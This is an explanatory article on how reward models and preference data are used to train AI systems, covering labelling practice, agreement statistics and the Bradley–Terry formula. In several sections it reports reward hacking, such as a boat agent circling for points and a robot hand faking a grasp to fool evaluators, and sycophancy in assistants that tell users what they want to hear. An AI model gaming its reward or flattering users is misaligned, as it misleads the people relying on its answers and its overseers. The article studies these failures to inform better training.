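# Learned judges in AI training: reward models, preference data and automated juries

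## Tasks without a cheap measure of success

Developers teach AI systems many of their skills by trial and error. A model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can check the result and provide the score. No such program exists for advice, explanation or prose, so developers use a judge to score or rank the answers. The judge can be a person, a model trained on people's choices, a general-purpose language model with written instructions, or a panel of several judges. A judge that is a trained model is called a learned judge, and training with one improves the system only to the extent that the answers it scores highly are good.

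### A sorting program and a letter to a patient

A tester can check a program that sorts numbers by feeding it thousands of lists and confirming that each output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input. A test of order alone would pass a program that always returned an empty list. With both checks and enough varied lists, a faulty program is unlikely to pass. Sorting is a verifiable task, meaning that a reliable check that takes little effort can mark the result right or wrong.

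A patient starts a new tablet for high blood pressure, feels dizzy when she stands up, and writes to ask whether she should stop taking it. A good reply has to be medically right, name the symptoms that mean she should call someone today, and be something she will read to the end. No program checks that. Waiting to see how she fares takes weeks and reveals little about the quality of the reply, because patients sometimes recover after bad advice and get worse after good advice. A physician could grade the reply, but that is expensive, and a second physician might disagree with the first. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem across open-ended medical questions, where an answer can be partly correct or incomplete, or contain an error with clinical consequences, and having an expert review every case costs too much.

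Much everyday use of chatbots resembles the letter more than the sorting program. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify messages from roughly a million conversations on the consumer versions of ChatGPT. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use, and programming 4.2% of messages. The 80% slightly overstates the share of tasks like the letter, because information seeking includes questions with a right answer, such as the qualifying time for the Boston Marathon. The 4.2% applies only to ChatGPT's consumer versions, and the same paper cites 33% for work-related conversations with Claude, a rival chatbot. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same study but counts more narrowly, putting open-ended requests at 56.4%.

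The boundary between the two kinds of task is blurry. A program could check parts of the letter, such as the name of the drug or the clinic's telephone number, and tests of the sorting program miss some of its qualities, such as whether a colleague could maintain it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of graded checklists, also points out that in mathematics, checking the final answer gives no information about the reasoning. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one scheme for both kinds of task. It grades an answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, each marked as met or not met. A verifiable task is the special case with a single criterion that a program can mark. The letter would need perhaps a dozen criteria, and a person or a model would have to read it to mark most of them.

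### Policy, reward and distance

A language model writes text piece by piece, giving each possible next piece a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The model being trained is called a policy when it is viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. A reward is a number given to an answer, and reinforcement learning is any procedure that adjusts the policy so that answers with higher rewards become more probable.

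The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published a version of the procedure that is simple enough to follow by hand. For each question the policy produces 16 answers. Each answer gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts it into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four drafts of the letter earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.14. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the lowest-scoring draft −1.4, the two middle ones zero, and the highest-scoring one +1.4. Training then makes the highest-scoring draft, and text like it, more probable, and the lowest-scoring one less so. None of these numbers measures the letter's effect on the patient. If the top draft scored 0.6 because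 it was longer, training will make the letters longer.

The method works very well when there is a dependable check. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero using only rewards based on fixed rules: whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known one, whether code passed a set of prepared tests, and whether the output followed the required format. The model's score on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The company did not use learned judges for these tasks because it had observed that policies exploit them during large-scale training. It also acknowledged that a dependable reward is hard to construct for tasks such as writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes how optimising writing without such a reward tends to produce fluent text of low quality.

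A judge can also improve answers without training the model. In best-of-n, a developer draws n answers from the model and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. With n = 16, the patient receives the highest-scoring of 16 letters.

Both methods move the output away from what the starting model would have written, and the usual measure of how far is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). Draw answers from the new policy, take for each the logarithm of how much more probable it has become than under the starting model, and average:

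$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If the starting model wrote one particular letter once in a hundred attempts and the trained policy writes it every time, the divergence is log 100, about 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 0.6 nats for n = 4 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000. Developers often subtract a small multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to the starting model. The divergence measures how much the policy has changed but not whether it has improved, so a policy that came to write all its letters in verse would have a large divergence even if the letters were no better.

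Gao and colleagues also distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score that the policy is trained to raise, from the gold reward, which is a stronger score that represents true quality and is kept out of the policy's training. For the letter, the gold reward might be the verdict of several careful physicians with unlimited time, which would be impractical to collect thousands of times. Gao and colleagues therefore treated a large model's scores as the truth. They trained smaller models to imitate those scores from comparisons, and trained the policy using only the smaller models' scores. They could then detect overoptimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

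### The boat that did not need to finish

Writing a scoring formula by hand avoids the considerable work of building a learned judge, but the formula can go wrong even in a game, as OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) shows. The company trained an agent (a policy that acts in an environment instead of writing text) to play CoastRunners, a boat race. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for their progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing quickly.

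Instead of completing the course, the agent settled in an isolated lagoon and turned in a wide circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players. The reward was the game's own score, and circling earned more points than completing the course, so training had not malfunctioned.

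DeepMind (2020) later explained the case as one of reward shaping, which means giving an agent points on the way to a goal so that it has something to learn from before it reaches the end. Such points can change which behaviour scores best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that each position has a fixed value and the agent earns only the change in value as it moves, so a full circle earns nothing. This fix suits a boat on a course, but it is much harder to see what the fixed values would be for sentences in a letter.

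Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gains reward from scoring errors instead of from doing the task better. OpenAI suggested in its post on the boat that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Six months later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) demonstrated training from human feedback in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train agents on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A person could not feasibly score everything an agent did, since these agents practise for hundreds or thousands of hours. So the researchers trained a second model to predict the person's judgments, and used its predictions to train the agent.

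A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. A reward model is trained on these judgments to score behaviour, so that preferred clips tend to score higher. Meanwhile, the agent trains to raise its score, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips. The researchers asked for comparisons because they found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them.

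OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that accompanied the paper, describes how a simulated robot called Hopper learned from 900 human comparisons to do backflips in sequence and land upright after each. The training took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated practice, and it used no hand-written reward. The team also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, which worked, though the flip was less elegant. The paper's own authors made the comparisons, and they knew precisely what they wanted to see. The backflip is therefore better evidence that learning from comparisons is convenient than that it makes new tasks possible.

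For a stricter test in the same paper, Christiano and colleagues took eight simulated robotics tasks that already had a reward formula. They hid the formula from the agent and used it only to measure the outcome, which makes it a gold reward in the sense above. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the formula itself. Contractors unfamiliar with the method made the comparisons for six of the tasks, and one of the authors made them for the other two. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were more mixed, and in Qbert the agent never beat the first level. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

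Two failures matter more for the letter than the successes do. When the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it rallied endlessly. The reward model had learned from early, clumsy play and captured only part of the aim. In the second failure, described in OpenAI's post, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. The human judgments themselves were wrong, so a reward model that predicted them perfectly would have reproduced the error. The team added thick lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

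OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, using 60,000 human labels to train a language model to summarise. The labellers preferred sentences copied whole from the source, so the model learned to copy. OpenAI had asked them only to make sure that summaries were accurate, and a copied sentence is unlikely to be inaccurate.

### Once round the loop

To train a model to write such letters, a developer would first collect comparisons. The starting model writes two replies to each of many patients' questions, and someone, perhaps a nurse, marks the better one. These records, called preference data, show which reply the person chose but not why.

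Next the developer builds the judge. To make a reward model, the developer trains a model on the records until it can score letters that no nurse has read. Its score for a letter unlike any in the collection is a guess. A language-model judge avoids some of this work because the developer gives an existing model written grading instructions, and may train it further.

Developers must then decide how long to train the policy against the judge. For general requests in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that another language model had compared. It used such preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

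Finally, someone checks the result by means other than the judge's score. If the new letters are reassuring but vague, the developer collects fresh comparisons of those letters and repeats the process. The Pong agent illustrates why this matters, since a judge trained only on the starting model's letters has no data on the habits that the policy picked up in training.

### Training judges and evaluation judges

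That check needs a separate judge whose scores are not used to train the policy. Motwani and colleagues trained a small language model to write short fiction, rewarding it with scores from a judge that applied a fixed rubric. The reward rose steadily almost to its maximum. A separate judge, GPT-5.2, compared the stories with those of the starting model and found no consistent improvement as training went on. The trained model beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons, but most of that gain came early, and the training reward did not show that it had stopped.

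The judges used in training and evaluation can be separate to different degrees. Gunjal and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, over a baseline whose judge gave a direct score without a rubric. They used the same model, gpt-4o-mini, as the judge in both training and evaluation. The criteria differed, which helps, but any mistakes gpt-4o-mini makes in reading medical answers would count in the policy's favour both times. Their much smaller gain of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test does not have this problem.

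*DeepSeek-R1* has a subtler overlap between training and evaluation. The last round of training raised the score on ArenaHard, a test in which GPT-4 compares chatbot answers, from 75.6 to 92.3, while results in mathematics and code changed little. GPT-4 is a different company's model, but the helpfulness reward was built from comparisons that used ArenaHard's prompt format, so some of the gain may come from a better fit to that format.

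Even a completely separate evaluation judge loses some of its independence with use. If a developer trains twenty versions of the letter-writer and releases the one the judge scores highest, the developer has run best-of-20 selection against that judge.

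## Preference data: how comparisons are collected and what they record

Preference data sets the standard a learned judge uses to score answers. The people who collect that data decide beforehand who compares the answers, what instructions they get, and which verdicts they can record. OpenAI described these choices in unusual detail for an early project on summaries, so readers can follow a single comparison from start to finish.

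### A pair of summaries about fleas

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and showed a randomly chosen pair of its summaries. The post is by a vet's assistant whose dogs have fleas. The only treatment that has worked is Comfortis, which the writer worries may harm the dogs. According to summary A, fleas are becoming resistant to most products, including Comfortis. According to summary B, nothing has worked and Comfortis is not a long-term solution. Both summaries are wrong about Comfortis, but the labeller still has to choose the better one.

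The labellers came from a freelancing site and two labelling companies, and OpenAI paid them by the hour. They started with paid practice on a shared set of pairs, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The written instructions list six qualities in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, but give no fixed rule for trading one against another.

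Before opening the post, the labeller reads each summary alone and writes down what it seems to mean. This brings out ambiguities that someone who already knows the story would miss. The labeller then reads the post and marks a nine-point scale that runs from confidence in A to confidence in B. The reward model learns only from which side of the scale the mark falls on. It receives the post, the two summaries and the winner, but no record that both summaries were wrong about Comfortis.

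Two projects in 2022 moved from summaries to general requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to compare answers for its InstructGPT models. A screening test selected people who were good at spotting harmful answers and sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. Most prompts came from customers, so the labellers had to guess what a stranger wanted. Each labeller ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, or 36 for nine answers, but comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them all together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, meaning that it fitted those examples too closely and did worse on new ones.

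Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic gave their labellers much less direction in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They found most of the labellers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. These workers chatted with a model about subjects of their choice and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. The researchers largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. For a second dataset, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two. The team chose which workers to keep by the quality of their writing and did not screen them for agreement.

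| Project | Size | How often two people chose the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 64,832 comparisons | 72% between labellers; about 73% between labellers and researchers |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 72.6% between the labellers who produced the training data; 77.3% in a separate group |
| Bai and colleagues, helpful and harmless data | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons | About 63% between workers and researchers |

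Guessing would give about 50% agreement. The project that gave its labellers the least direction had the lowest agreement, though the pairs differed between projects, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the 320 or so pairs they checked were a poor sample of their data. Closer supervision also leads labellers to apply the research team's own standard. On one subset of the summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this influence, describing InstructGPT as fitted to the preferences of its labellers and researchers, not to human values in general.

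### Comparisons, marks and ties

Labellers could instead mark each answer out of ten, which would also show how far apart two answers are. But one person might give a seven to an answer that another would give a five. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare answers more consistently than they score them. Scoring becomes even less consistent when different kinds of judge contribute to one dataset. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, ruled out marks for a dataset labelled by both people and language models because they saw no practical way to hold both to one standard.

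There is also some evidence in favor of scores, however. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used them in its experiments, citing earlier research in which annotators agreed most when they saw several outputs together but scored each one separately.

The format also limits what anyone can later recover from the data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses two datasets with different formats. In PRISM, people score every answer from 1 to 100, so four answers would yield six comparisons, each with a margin. In Community Alignment, people pick the best of four answers, which yields three comparisons and leaves the order of the other three unknown.

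Researchers tend to leave out near-ties. Anthropic's workers could say how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues dropped every pair with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so a moderate preference counts as much as a strong one. Stiennon and colleagues left out pairs marked as equal when they calculated agreement, so their figure of roughly three in four covers only pairs on which both people had a preference. The figure would probably be lower with ties included.

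### What agreement of three in four allows

Suppose that a share $q$ of labellers would choose summary A for a particular pair. Two labellers picked at random agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If a fraction $q$ of labellers prefer one response in a pair, the best possible judge picks the majority's choice and matches a single labeller with probability $\max(q, 1-q)$. If every pair divides labellers 84 to 16, two labellers agree 73% of the time, and the best judge matches 84% of labels. Labellers would also agree 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, but then no judge could match more than 73% of labels. For any other mix of easy and hard pairs with the same overall agreement, the best judge matches between 73% and 84% of labels.

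Real reward models score close to the bottom of that range. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the fifth. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a reward model at 72% is almost as good as its labels permit or 12 points short.

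Whether labellers make the same errors matters more than how many errors they make. Random mistakes cancel out, so a reward model with enough data can still learn which answer most people prefer. But if labellers share a bias, such as favouring longer answers, collecting more labels only makes the model learn that bias more precisely.

Agreement also depends on the pair. Stiennon and colleagues report agreement of about 85% for the most proficient labellers on the easiest comparisons, which paired a summary sampled from an early model with one written by a person. Agreement fell to about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, which paired two summaries from the same trained policy. A developer needs these hard comparisons once the policy has improved, because its answers then differ only slightly.

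Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three labels for each pair raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Leaving out low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out labels from the less reliable workers did not help.

### Labels written by models

Human labels are expensive, so researchers soon looked for substitutes. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as the labeller. They gathered 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. They then showed GPT-4 all four answers together, and it marked each from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 was given a written description of what each mark meant and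 had to give its reasons. This produced about 340,000 comparisons, nearly three times as many as in Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 was also in the pool of 17, so it sometimes marked its own answers.

To see whether these labels resembled human ones, Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. These figures are lower than those from 2020 and 2022 partly because allowing ties makes three verdicts possible, which reduces the agreement expected from guessing to 33%. On this evidence GPT-4 could replace one student without much loss, but on reasoning tasks the students' verdicts were closer than GPT-4's to the results an expert got by working out the correct answers.

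A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted human choices in four other datasets 66.8% of the time on average. Adding human-labelled data, including training data from three of those four sources, raised this to 71.0%. Some of that gain comes from training on the same kind of data as the test, so the fourth source is more informative. The extra human labels made almost no difference there (65.1% against 65.2%).

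Developers can also use judgments that people made for other reasons. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes Stanford Human Preferences, which holds 385,000 comparisons inferred from votes on Reddit comments. The dataset records a comment as preferred if it was posted later than another and still scored higher, because earlier comments have more time to collect votes. The voters had no instructions on how to judge comments, so a joke may score higher than a correct answer.

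Newer collections often combine such sources. *RightDiff* (2026) starts with labeled pairs and has a large language model list the differences between the two answers, write criteria and reach a verdict. It discards any case where the model's verdict contradicts the existing label. This removes many of the model's mistakes, but it also removes cases where the model was right and the existing label was wrong. One of the sources needs no judgment because its builders insert bugs into working programs and therefore know which version is better.

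### Sorting forty million pairs

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI assembled the largest collection described here. They pooled 40 million existing comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking. They believed it was the largest curated collection at the time. Later work often uses far less data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for example, trained on 130,000 examples, mostly from UltraFeedback and an earlier Skywork set of 80,000.

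The team could not check 40 million pairs by hand, so it used human judgments to guide language models. Annotators verified a small set under a strict protocol that required them to look up factual claims with a search engine and have code run. They could ask a language model for help but could not let it decide the verdict. The team then tested a reward model on these verified pairs, found the ones the model got wrong, and searched the pool for similar pairs. Several language models labelled those, given human verdicts as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

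The team kept each remaining pair without relabelling it if the reward model's preference matched the existing label, and passed the others to the language models. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided a further check.

In an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. When the pairs were checked, scores rose as more were added, and about 290,000 were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had nearly nine times as many parameters. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for that earlier model.

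Liu and colleagues also measured where the improvement came from. In a test on a single round, checking by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, and human checking added 2.3. A further test varied what the human annotators had to work with:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model, no new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
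| Also notes on the task and on what to look for | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Each group of annotations covered a different subset of pairs, and the subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be noise. This raises doubts about the older datasets, whose labellers worked in a similar way, by reading two answers and picking one. The benefit of human labelling here came mostly from people who had the means to check the answers.

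Some of the discarded labels were apparently the wrong way round. When Liu and colleagues reversed discarded pairs and added them back, the average benchmark score rose again, from 85.8 to 88.6. However, this result treats the benchmarks' own labels as the standard for which labels are wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists such benchmarks, whose labels come from one person, a majority vote, upvotes or a check of correctness.

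### Length, confidence and agreement

Length is the simplest thing besides quality that labellers favour. The summarising policy trained by Stiennon and colleagues learned to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of its lead over a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after a correction for length. Some of the preference for length was reasonable, because a longer summary can cover more of the post, but a label doesn't record whether the labeller chose a summary for its coverage or only for its length.

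Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers check 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition or refusing a reasonable request. A separate group gave the same outputs an overall rating from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it the most. Factual errors and misreported source material lowered it much less, so an answer could be wrong and still score well.

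For the main experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions that made models write in a cautious or an authoritative style, or in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers assessed 1,500 of these outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in the assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the normal ones, although the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with the overall mark at 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. That correlation could arise because better answers sound more confident. The finding about missed errors is stronger because the hidden instructions changed the tone deliberately. Its weakness is that the researchers served as the experts and knew what they were looking for.

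Inattention does not explain this. Hosking and colleagues included some answers to a different question, and the crowdworkers rated them below the genuine ones more than 97% of the time. The crowdworkers also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, though there was no reason for those answers to be less factual. They seem to have found further faults in an answer once they had decided it was bad.

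Labels can also reward agreement with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that all five AI assistants they tested tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, a behaviour known as sycophancy. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the preference data.

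They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the two replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. Each feature $\phi_i$ takes the value +1 if reply A has more of it, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if neither does. A statistical model then gives each feature a weight $\alpha_i$ and predicts the human choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

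If the replies match on every feature, the sum is zero and the probability is 50%. A difference in any single feature moved that probability by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also raised a reply's chance of being chosen. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, close to the figure of about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

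The workers who wrote the messages in this dataset also judged the replies, so a reply that matched the user's beliefs also matched the labeller's. InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged replies to other people's messages, so they had less reason to feel flattered when a reply agreed with the user.

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is mistaken, and Sharma and colleagues' feature did not distinguish those cases from others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) took this distinction into account when it re-examined Anthropic's data along with Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs tied, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. The paper still finds a bias, but one that varies with the subject,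 the user's claim and how the labels were collected.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests whether preference data is the main source of sycophancy. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before they use preferences. The study identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly the training examples from each stage matched it. Preference data matched it more strongly than the example answers did for only one model, OLMo 3. The study compared the contents of the data, so it does not show how much training against a reward model amplifies a small bias.

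### Slips and differences of taste

An 84-to-16 split can arise because 16% of labellers misread the answers, or because 16% prefer brevity to detail. The agreement figures are the same in both cases, and so is the benefit of taking a majority vote of three labellers. But correcting the minority's labels in the second case would erase a real preference.

Some disagreements disappear when people judge more carefully. When OpenAI's researchers discussed the summaries, their agreement rose to about 95%, although discussion can also lead people to agree without showing who was right. Skywork's gains from search tools are clearer evidence, because whether a claim is false doesn't depend on who is judging it.

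Other disagreements arise when a single question covers two qualities. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately. Agreement was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% for a single overall verdict. Two people might agree that one letter to the dizzy patient is more reassuring and the other is more careful about warning signs, but still prefer different letters.

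To find lasting differences of taste, researchers need to know who gave each label. Most early datasets include little of this information. Of the 21 summary labellers who answered OpenAI's voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. PRISM, by contrast, records the demographic and cultural backgrounds of its 1,500 participants, who come from 75 countries and judged 21 language models, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Community Alignment (2025) also keeps extensive information about its labellers, some of whom explain in their own words why they preferred an answer.

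A researcher can use such records to test whether one person's choices follow a pattern that another's do not, which random mistakes would not produce. In PRISM, however, participants wrote their own prompts, so two people seldom judged the same pair of answers, and a difference between their choices may reflect what they asked as well as what they like. If a developer pools the labels without keeping track of who gave them, even this limited evidence is lost, and a reward model that gives each answer one score will tend to favor the answers that the majority prefers.

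## Turning comparisons into a score

A reward model learns from labellers' choices between answers to give each answer a score. The method takes a few lines of mathematics, which also determine what the score can mean.

### One output and one formula

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that already follows instructions, adding a layer that returns a single number instead of probabilities for the next piece of text (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). The model reads a prompt $x$ and one complete answer $y$, and returns that number as the score $r(x,y)$.

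Training then needs a rule that links two scores to the chance that a labeller picks one answer over the other. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a strength of $e^{r}$, and an answer's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

The best scores are those that make the recorded choices most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product of all those probabilities into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into a loss to minimise. Each comparison contributes

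$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model gives letter A a score of 1.2 and letter B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a nurse prefers A is σ(0.8), or 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if she prefers A, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if she prefers B.

The slope of the loss determines how much each label changes the scores. Its size is one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice, which is 0.31 if the nurse chose A and 0.69 if she chose B. Labels given a low probability therefore change the scores most, and mistaken labels are often among them. If 69% of nurses choose A, the changes in the two directions cancel and the gap stays at 0.8. If 84% choose A, the gap settles at log(0.84/0.16), or about 1.66. If every nurse chooses A, the gap grows until training stops or a penalty on large scores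 limits it.

The Bradley–Terry formula is an assumption about how people choose. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* derives it from a broader model in which each answer's score is drawn from a distribution and the answer with the higher score wins. The formula follows only for particular distributions. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study what happens when real choices do not follow the formula. They prove that training minimises the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appears in the data. If some set of scores fits all the true probabilities, training on unlimited data recovers those probabilities. Otherwise it gives the closest approximation, with the most weight on the pairs the developer collected most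 often.

Pukdee and colleagues show that a developer can make the formula hold exactly by using one process to write the winning answers and another, independent process to write the losing ones. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first process is to write it than the second. A letter could earn a high score by resembling the first process's letters in length and tone as much as in medical content.

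### A score without a zero

Adding 100 to both letters' scores changes neither the difference between them nor the loss. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that two reward functions predict the same preferences if they differ only by an amount $f(x)$, which may depend on the prompt but not on the answer. The added amount can therefore be different for every patient. Developers often shift the scores to average zero, but this is a convention and adds no information about quality.

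The lack of a fixed zero doesn't harm training. The advantage formula in *DeepSeek-R1* subtracts the group's mean, which removes any constant added to the scores, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions differing only by a constant share the same best policy under a KL penalty. Adding a constant also doesn't change which letter best-of-16 picks. But if all sixteen letters are dangerous, it still picks one of them, and the labels don't establish a score below which a letter is unsafe to send. A clinic that wanted to send letters automatically above some threshold would need other data to set it, such as physicians' verdicts on whether individual letters are acceptable.

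*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much about the reward even unlimited comparisons could leave undetermined, for an agent that moves through an environment and earns a reward at each step. The paper treats a data source as a function from the true reward to the data. Reward functions that would produce identical data therefore can't be told apart using that source. This ambiguity matters only if it changes what the developer wants to compute, such as the best policy.

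| What people compare | What unlimited data still leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Any possible stretches of behaviour, with errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula | Rewards for steps that cannot occur |
| Complete runs from a starting state, with the same kind of errors | Rewards for steps the agent can never reach, and potential-based shaping with one shared value for all starting states |
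| Any possible stretches, with no errors | Rewards for impossible steps and the scale of all rewards; in some environments, everything except their order and which are zero |
| Gambles between complete runs, with no errors | The scale, in addition to everything left open for complete runs with errors |

In the table's first row, the rewards have a fixed zero because the stretches include an empty one, whose total is zero by definition. Someone who compares a stretch with the empty one judges whether that behaviour is better than nothing. Comparisons of finished letters are closer to comparisons of complete runs. Potential-based shaping, the adjustment that DeepMind discussed for the boat race, moves credit between steps and here changes the total of every complete run by the same amount. Labellers don't compare letters written to different patients, so the constant for letters can vary by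 prompt.

Labellers who make errors provide more information than labellers who never do. A labeller who never erred would always pick the better of two letters, whether it was slightly better or far better. With errors of the assumed kind, a slightly better letter might win 55% of comparisons and a far better one 95%, so the win rate shows the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and would fail for many other kinds. Their theorems also assume unlimited data, and they think real data is unlikely to meet the assumptions perfectly. The order of two scores is therefore more reliable than the distance between them.

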